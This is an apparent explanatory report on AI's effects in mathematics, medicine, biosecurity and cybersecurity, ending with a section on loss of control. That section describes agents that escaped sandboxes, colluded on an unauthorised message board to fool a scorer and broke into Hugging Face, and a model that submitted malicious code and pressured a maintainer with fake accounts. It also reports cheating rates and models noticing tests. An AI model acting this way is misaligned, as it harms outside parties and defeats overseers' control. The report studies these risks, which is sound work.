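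Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but do not yet know why. Alpöge published no paper. He had said that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he had padded it as a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the actual length is about 60,000 pages.

An earlier AI proof suggests how people might come to understand the proofs AI produces. David Turturean used an AI research system and an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that ordinary computers can efficiently imitate certain quantum algorithms on most inputs. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) then worked to understand the proof and wrote an exposition of it. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* presents the argument in four main steps and gives weaker numerical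 bounds to make the ideas clearer. They used Anthropic's public models in the process, so LLMs can help people understand proofs as well as produce them.

Outside number theory the immediate gain is small, partly because engineers long ago found ways to avoid relying on the hypothesis. In 1976 Gary Miller designed a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be right only if a generalised form of the hypothesis, which Alpöge's work also covers, was true. Software that makes encryption keys commonly uses Michael Rabin's randomised version of the test, which doesn't depend on the hypothesis. After 40 rounds, Rabin's version has less than one chance in 10²⁴ of accepting a number that isn't prime, so although certainty is a large improvement for mathematicians, it makes hardly any practical difference to a bank.

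### What the proofs have cost mathematicians

Mathematicians have gained the most from these results and are also the first to report being harmed by them. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released its October batch.

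The survey measures expectations rather than lost jobs, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. But these expectations can still do damage if talented students leave because of them. Young mathematicians have usually earned posts by solving problems that are impressive but can be finished in a few years, and a model can now attempt thousands of such problems. If fewer young mathematicians stay, fewer people will be left to explain proofs such as Alpöge's.

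The extra papers are a burden on reviewers too. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the server where mathematicians and physicists post papers before publication, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the limit a stopgap and complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). About 21,000 people could submit that many papers without breaking the rule, so a cap on individuals does little when many people each write slightly more. It also restricts a careful researcher with three good results as much as one with three thin ones.

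### Diagnosis

Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, so researchers often test diagnostic systems on cases that doctors have already solved. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) describes an early version of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's LLM-based diagnostic system. One model plays a panel of doctors, one of whom lists possible diagnoses while another chooses tests and another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A second model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked. This is harder than answering an exam question that includes all the relevant facts. The researchers also add up the costs, which penalises ordering every available test.

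On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that the system was right in 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36 per cent for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it scored 80 per cent against 47 per cent. The emergency result matters more for most patients. The harder cases test generalists on work they seldom finish alone, since they would normally send a patient with a baffling rare disease to a specialist.

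Simulated cases already describe the illness in medical language, whereas real patients forget symptoms or mention the important one as they are leaving. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) found that LLMs working alone from written scenarios identified a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. Members of the public who consulted the models about the same scenarios identified one less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people using whatever they normally would at home. They left out details and didn't always follow good suggestions. The models tested are now old, and a doctor would ask better questions, but a newer model still depends on what its user tells it.

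Simulated cases also misrepresent how common diseases are in practice. Journals publish cases because they are unusual, while most people with a headache have nothing serious. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a system detects 83 per cent of those cases but wrongly flags 2 per cent of patients without it. Out of 100,000 patients, it would flag 83 who have the disease and 1,998 who don't, so only about 4 per cent of its warnings would be right. For real patients, each false warning can lead to scans, biopsies and weeks of fear.

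There is some evidence that language models can help clinicians make fewer mistakes with real patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. An OpenAI model checked clinicians' notes during visits and flagged possible mistakes, but the clinicians made every decision. Independent doctors later reviewed a sample of the records and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those who didn't. Afterwards, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

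This modest study is better evidence of benefits to patients than MAI-DxO's much larger margin, because the clinicians were treating people who had come in ill. It also shows why health benefits are hard to demonstrate. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real reduction in errors changes the average outcome very little. A trial would need many more patients, or sicker ones, to show that the tool saves lives.

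### Enzymes and drugs

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to cut up the DNA of invading viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person works in ten years at a full-time job. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

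It is also unclear who made the discovery first. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calls it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic implied. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. Two groups searching the same public databases could well find the same enzymes independently. But if the Copenhagen team already had them, the only benefit of Anthropic's search is that it brought the discovery forward, perhaps by months.

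CRISPR's history shows how much work remains after such a discovery. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could direct CRISPR to cut chosen stretches of DNA, and British regulators approved the first treatment based on it, for two inherited blood disorders, in 2023. This took eleven years even though researchers already understood the system's function at the start. The new enzymes, like most enzymes, may have no medical use.

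LLMs have also proposed drugs. *Robin* (Ghareeb et al., 2025) describes a group of LLM agents that read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested treatments and experiments. People ran the experiments, and the agents analysed the results and proposed the next round. The agents settled on ripasudil, an eye drug that Japanese doctors already prescribe for glaucoma, after it made retinal cells in a dish better at clearing away debris. Since doctors already know a good deal about its safety in people, a trial could begin sooner than for a new molecule. But the evidence in *Robin* comes only from cells in a dish, and many drugs that work in cells fail in patients.

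Rentosertib, a better-known AI drug, has gone further, though its molecule did not come from an LLM. Insilico Medicine designed it mainly with other kinds of generative model, to treat a fatal scarring of the lungs. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Medicine*, gave 71 patients either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Each group had only about 18 patients, so the result justifies a larger trial but not prescribing the drug. The company began the project around 2019, so even with a fast start, it took about six years to get results from a small trial.

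### What larger benefits would need

Speeding up drug discovery does little for medicine if nothing else changes. Suppose a drug takes 12 years from first idea to approval, four of them before human trials. If LLMs cut those four years to one, the first drugs would arrive three years sooner, saving people who would have died waiting. But if hospitals can run only a fixed number of trials each year, the number of new drugs approved each year stays the same, and the extra candidates wait for trials.

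Choosing better drug candidates would do more. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If LLMs could raise that to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, without making any trial shorter or less careful. This requires predicting what a molecule will do in a human body, and the existing literature may not contain enough information for any model to do that. Laboratories would have to produce new measurements, and companies would have to share the results of failed trials, which they often keep private.

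Clinics can use existing treatments better without any new biology, as the Nairobi clinics did by making fewer mistakes. If a tool like theirs prevented one serious error in every 1,000 visits, it would prevent a million errors a year across a billion visits. Finding out whether it can do that will take trials that count deaths and hospital admissions. The results will depend on whether clinics have electricity, drugs in stock and someone with time to act on the tool's warnings.

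## How much can language models help people cause mass harm?

The knowledge that helps a biologist design a treatment can also help somebody design a weapon. How dangerous this makes a model depends on its uplift, or how much it adds to what people can do without it. A model that recites what every library holds gives no uplift to somebody who can use a library. In computer attacks, criminals and spies already get real uplift from models. In biology, novices get a great deal of it on paper, but the one large laboratory trial found little. Biology could still be the greater danger, because a disease can spread by itself. (Agents can also cause harm that nobody asked for, which is a separate risk.)

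### Tests of knowledge

The simplest method compares a model's answers to hard questions with those of experts. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of reasoning models in the sciences, reports that expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and outperformed 94 per cent of the experts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment, reports that OpenAI's latest model scored about 61 per cent, excluding questions it refused to answer.

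The scoring makes the gap look wider than it is. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question offers four to ten statements, and that an answer has to pick out all the true ones. With five statements, somebody who judges each one correctly 74 per cent of the time gets 22 per cent of the questions right, while somebody who is correct just over 90 per cent of the time gets 61 per cent. The model is still clearly ahead, but the experts know much more than you would guess from their score.

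Zhang and colleagues also tested how much models help people who are not biologists. They gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with LLMs outperformed experts on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't using them to full effect. About nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

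All of this took place on computers. A written question already uses the right technical terms and has a correct answer, but a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and may not recognise a wrong reply. Laboratory results are also messier than exam questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 tasks in November 2026, partly because charts and images chosen for scientific papers may not reflect how ambiguous routine experiments can be.

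### Novices in the laboratory

A randomised trial avoids this problem by having people do the work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave each up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers had the models' safety filters switched off. The participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

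Four people with LLMs (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) finished the core tasks. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 people with strong forecasting records and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology to predict the result. The predictions averaged 27 per cent with LLMs and 12 per cent without.

Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. The confidence interval is consistent with LLMs cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The LLM group did slightly better on other measures. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the LLM group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and the LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling all the tasks,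 Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a simpler task with bacteria and also found no significant difference. One explanation for both results is that the tasks require tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by doing or watching. In the larger trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

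Bad advice from the models is another explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the larger trial by reading participants' chats and notebooks. They found that only 29 people with LLMs had used the right materials and method for one task, whereas the original analysis had counted 56 as having chosen the right materials. Twelve of the 29 completed the task, a rate of 41 per cent. The original count put the rate at 21 per cent, which made poor hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. If all 60 people in the LLM group who reached this step had received good advice and been as good with their hands as those 29, about 25 would have completed the task.

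Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a repeat of the trial, though that would still need to be tested. Long trials are also hard to keep up to date. GPT-5 came out during this one, and the results appeared six months after the trial ended. In lessons published by METR (2026), one of the people who ran the trial noted that studies of this depth often don't fit into companies' release cycles.

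### Experts and red teams

People with laboratory training may be better to study than novices, because they need less help and can tell when a model is wrong. Developers therefore run red-team exercises in which some experts play attackers and others grade what they produce. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, separates two levels of danger. A model at the lower level could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. A model at the higher level could replace the few specialists whose knowledge a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower level, as a precaution, but not the higher.

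The biology experts gave the model a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saves an expert meaningful time. Nobody compared it to a world-leading specialist. Two chemistry experts likened it to a knowledgeable colleague while a third gave it zero, so the scores depend heavily on who does the grading. The model tended to present optimistic plans and revise them only when challenged. It made errors of scale that an expert would notice and a beginner would carry forward. If that is typical, models give more help to people who already know more, which would explain part of the difference between the laboratory trial and the experts' ratings.

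In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team had a biologist and someone skilled at using LLMs. The biologists on two teams were specialists in plant disease, and those on the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best general team beat a specialist team on every measure. This suggests that a model can make up for much of a lack of expertise, at least in planning, though the exercise had only five teams.

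Models are saving people more and more time on these plans, but the plans are still poor and would probably fail. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a trial in which participants wrote virology protocols. Those using the model made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a later planning exercise in which no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders thought that work done with Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

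Developers run most of these exercises on their own products, with few graders, and the judgements are becoming harder to make. Anthropic called its decision on Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Safeguards can also fail by accident. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters off, refused only 2 per cent of requests for help evading the checks on DNA orders, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request, but it might not have done so without an outside test.

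### Computer attacks

There is evidence from real operations that language models can help with computer attacks. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude as an agent against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made a handful of decisions in each intrusion. If so, the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns. The real gain was probably smaller, because people had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work or supposed secrets that were already public. Anthropic also published few technical details that outsiders could use to test its account.

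In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected companies and software projects so that they could repair flaws first. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model that month and found that it succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises. In three out of ten attempts, it also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which no earlier model had finished. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result is better evidence of the danger to badly protected firms than to well-defended ones such as banks.

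Holding the model back gave defenders some extra months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced in June that everyone could use Fable 5, which has safeguards, while a small group of defenders got the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. By November, organisations doing security or biomedical research could apply for access to the latest Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Other companies had been catching up. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in testing, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks that exploited them.

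Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to remove the model's hacking skill by taking material about cyberattacks out of the training data. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and reasoning about how software behaves, and Moonshot could hardly remove those abilities without ruining the model. Moonshot made the weights public in November, so anyone can now train the missing material back in, and the company can't recall the copies.

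### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves spent months preparing, held sham job interviews, and hijacked an AI tool.

The Binance hack does not prove what criminals can do with AI, because the hijacked AI tool was Binance's own. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The history of the group the FBI named supports him. The FBI also blamed that group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and investigators explained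 that theft without any hijacked AI tool.

The Binance theft is therefore poor evidence of uplift, since nobody has shown that the thieves achieved more with a model of their own than they could have without one. It is better evidence that a company gives attackers something new to deceive when it gives an AI tool access to its systems. This danger grows as more companies use such tools, even if attackers never use models of their own.

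### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The skill used to find a software flaw can also be used to repair it. It is hard to give that skill to defenders without also giving it to attackers, because a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whoever sends it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without its production safeguards, the model helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but also refused malicious requests least often.

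If repairs are slow, discovering a flaw helps attackers more than defenders. In April, Anthropic said that more than 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired. Publishing a repair doesn't end the danger either, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. If users take 30 days to install an update and attackers need 90 days to work out how to exploit the flaw it repairs, nearly everyone is protected in time. If a model cuts the 90 days to one, users are exposed for 29 days.

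This favours attackers while old software is still widely used. In the longer run defenders should do better, because developers can have a model search new programs for flaws before releasing them, and might then leave few to find. Hospital machines and factory controllers that nobody updates will be the hardest to protect.

As with computers, a biological attacker needs to succeed only once, but biological defenses can't be distributed like a software update. Models may help design vaccines, and suppliers can check orders for dangerous DNA. Somebody still has to test, make and deliver a vaccine before it protects anyone.

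### Influence campaigns

Models can easily write fluent propaganda in any language, but getting people to read it is harder. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that had used ChatGPT (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They also used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents. Some of the claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

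That is about 14 articles for each invented journalist, which a few human writers could have written. The campaigns' limited reach came largely from methods older than LLMs, such as front organisations and other people's publications. But OpenAI sees only the campaigns it catches on its own service, and the better ones may be harder to catch. An official denial doesn't show that anybody changed their mind.

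Language models are also getting better at running influence campaigns. In Anthropic's simulated campaigns, a version of Opus 5.5 with less safety training did better than the earlier Opus 5. But people's attention is limited, and thousands of fake accounts compete for it with each other as well as with everyone else. Such campaigns are likely to have the largest effects where a small shift matters, as in a close election.

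### Which harms need better models

Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, ranked the harms of AI by how capable a model each one needs. Carlini, a security researcher, wrote the essay in March 2025, between jobs at Google and Anthropic. In 2019 he had gone to a dinner about GPT-2 to argue that OpenAI was being unreasonably cautious with it. GPT-2 did turn out to be harmless, but he later decided he had been right for the wrong reasons, because the model was too incompetent to hurt anyone. Likewise, the null results from the 2025 laboratory trials may reflect only the limits of the models tested.

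| Harm | Models it needs, compared with those of March 2025 | What limits its size |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing | Hardly any better | Victims' money |
| Mass surveillance | Slightly better | What a state can record |
| Mass unemployment | Quite a bit better | The jobs machines can do at lower cost |
| One person making a biological weapon | Much better | Very little, if the disease spreads by itself |

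Phishing means tricking people into handing over money or passwords, and it works best when the message is tailored to the victim. Suppose a criminal spends $200 worth of time researching each victim, and one victim in 100 pays. Each success then costs $20,000, so only rich people are worth attacking. If a model does the research for 50 cents, each success costs $50, and nearly everyone becomes worth attacking. The criminal needs a cheap model more than a brilliant one, and Carlini notes that models had become about 100 times cheaper in three years.

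Models that companies already use can also cause harm through their mistakes, without any further progress. Landlords and employers screen applicants with AI, and people they wrongly reject may never learn why. Surveillance required models only slightly better than those of early 2025, and developers have since released much better ones. Laws are the remaining obstacle, and they only help if governments obey them. Carlini worries that a government using AI for surveillance could depend on far fewer people to stay in power. States have always needed many people to watch the others, and some of them refuse or talk to the press, which software doesn't do. Such a government might stay in power indefinitely, even though it could watch only a limited number of people.

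### Harms with and without a ceiling

Fraud and theft are limited because each new loss requires another victim with something to take. The Binance thieves, for example, could not steal more than Binance held. A poison harms only the people it reaches. Software that copies itself from one computer to another can spread much further than its makers intended, but it can't infect machines without the flaw it exploits, and owners can often restore infected machines from backups. An attack that cut off electricity or water for weeks would be more serious because it could kill people.

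A contagious disease grows without any more work by the attacker. If each infected person infects two others, an outbreak that starts with one person reaches about a billion new people in its thirtieth round. Starting with a thousand people would save only ten rounds. The size of the original attack therefore hardly matters, and neither do the attacker's resources once the disease is spreading. If nobody is immune at first and people do nothing to stop it, a standard model gives the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, as the solution of

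z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

where R is the number of people that each case infects at the start. For R = 1.5 the share is 58 per cent, for R = 2 it is 80 per cent, and for R = 3 it is 94 per cent. The ceiling is close to the whole human population, although how many would die depends on the disease.

People respond to outbreaks, and an outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. But responding takes time. If each round of infection takes five days, thirty rounds take five months, while the first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval. A model that designed a vaccine in a day would shorten only part of those 11 months. Detecting an outbreak early and slowing its spread would give people more time for the other steps.

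## Could language models cause catastrophe by acting outside human control?

An agent can do harm that nobody asked for, because it picks its own steps towards a goal and its operators may not have thought to forbid the harmful ones. Usually people can stop the agent and repair the damage. In a loss of control, AI systems act against human wishes in ways that nobody can stop or reverse.

In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024), Seth Baum, who directs a think tank that studies global catastrophes, listed seven characteristics that AI systems might need for such a takeover and found that the LLMs of the day fell far short. LLMs have since changed a good deal on most of the seven, and in 2026 agents attacked real organisations without anyone telling them to.

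### A rapid route and a gradual one

Baum describes two routes to a takeover catastrophe, in which AI systems control the world and use that control disastrously. On the rapid route, a single system becomes far more capable, perhaps by improving its own code or seizing computing power, and then defeats everyone who tries to stop it. On the gradual route, people hand more and more of the economy to many connected AI systems because they work well. Eventually the systems can run without human help, and removing them would destroy services that people need to live.

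Neither route requires a machine that hates people. Baum gives the example of systems built to maximise economic production, which might automate everything and leave most people to starve. In his example for the rapid route, an LLM turns the world into a factory for predicting text because predicting text is its goal. This example is less convincing, because training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, but it doesn't follow that the network wants a low loss. Similarly, evolution favoured people who had many descendants, but plenty of people don't want any.

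### Seven characteristics and one equation

Baum took the first six characteristics from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on the rapid route and added the seventh to cover what a system would do with its power.

1. Self-amplification: the system can raise its own abilities, for example by getting more computing power.
2. Strategy: it can plan towards distant goals while intelligent opponents try to stop it.
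3. Manipulation: it can get people and institutions to help it, knowingly or not.
4. Hacking: it can exploit security flaws for its own ends.
5. Technology research: it can invent things that give it power over people.
6. Economic productivity: it can earn money, or do so much of the world's work that the economy no longer needs people.
7. Dangerous goals: it pursues something that would lead to takeover and catastrophe.

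He combines them in an equation:

R = P(T) × P(K)

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe. P(T) is the probability that the system is able to take over, which depends on the first six characteristics. P(K) is the probability that a system with this ability would use it and cause a catastrophe, which depends on its goals.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 2 per cent chance of being able to take over and, if it is able, a 50 per cent chance of having dangerous goals. The risk that it has both the ability and the goals is 1 per cent. If its successor has a 20 per cent chance of being able to take over, and better training halves the chance of dangerous goals to 25 per cent, the risk is 5 per cent, five times higher despite the better training. To keep the risk at 1 per cent, developers would have to cut the chance of dangerous goals to 5 per cent.

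Baum calls the model highly simplified and gives no formula for P(T), though the choice of formula greatly affects the result. If a system needs all six abilities and has a 50 per cent chance of each, its chance of having all six is 1.6 per cent if they are independent, but 50 per cent if they always arrive together. LLMs fall somewhere in between, since the same training improves many abilities at once. A takeover might also need only some of the six, or something not on the list. And the ability to take over depends on the opposition as well as the system, so P(T) can rise because people have become careless.

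### Baum's verdict on the models of 2024

Baum thought strategy was arguably the most important ability, and LLMs were bad at it. In one test he cites, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still makes sense with its words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. It offered "We need both to survive", which makes no sense reversed. LLMs could improve themselves in narrow exercises, but companies and their human researchers drove nearly all the progress. In hacking and science, people used LLMs as tools.

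The models Baum assessed did better at manipulation and economic productivity. GPT-4 had reportedly persuaded a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites, by claiming to be a person with poor eyesight. Baum concluded that the models had a low, perhaps very low, probability of being able to take over. He didn't put it at zero, because the models might have undiscovered abilities, nobody knows exactly what a takeover requires, and a deceptive system might hide what it can do.

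### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with some of their usual safeguards off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to communicate, got onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into part of OpenAI's own research network. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

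METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. She had expected to find a few agents that had each escaped separately.

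She had also expected the agents to be after the answers. Within hours they had worked out how to get them, but they believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had reached its answer, so the attack gained them nothing.

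OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to its own training, in which this kind of cheating had become more common and earned rewards. The exercises also made it worse, because the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among those 198. Agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working. Some recognised in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised. When one agent paused over this, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

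The known damage was small. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and it found no sign that they had altered its public models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

### Claude Mythos 5 in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience the same month. It asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately provided and cyber safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, so such actions occurred in one of the other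 79 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

A belief that everything was part of the exercise seems to explain the model's behaviour at most partly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't tell at first when the agent had understood that its actions were real. AISI's researchers then replayed the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked frequently in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.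 Telling it that the target was a real person with no part in the test didn't lower the rate of attacks. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

Anthropic judged the conduct no less harshly, calling it "a severe form of dishonesty". Together, the two accounts make the defence hard to accept, because a model that had good reasons to believe it was in a simulation should have changed its behaviour when those reasons went away.

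The defence is better in four other cases described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models got into outsiders' systems during tests after evaluators had wrongly told them that they had no internet access.

### How often agents misbehave

Anthropic found three of those four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It later widened the search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. But Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs at AISI. An average over millions of ordinary tasks is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave on a hard task with an open internet connection.

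Ordinary cheating is much more common. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the share of runs in which agents cheated across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
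| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates for two models from one company differ by a factor of nearly eight, so cheating isn't a fixed property of LLMs and developers can do something about it. If even the lowest rate held in everyday use, there would be 8,000 cases in a million runs, though most would be trivial. A low rate also doesn't establish whether a model behaves well or has noticed the test. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in its replays but remarked more often that they were being tested.

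Outsiders have no such figures for the strongest models, which the companies use only internally. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer thought their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Those models had been hard to contain in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. This evidence is second-hand and includes no numbers. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic responded, sensibly, that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had never been released outside OpenAI's research programme.

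### The seven characteristics in 2026

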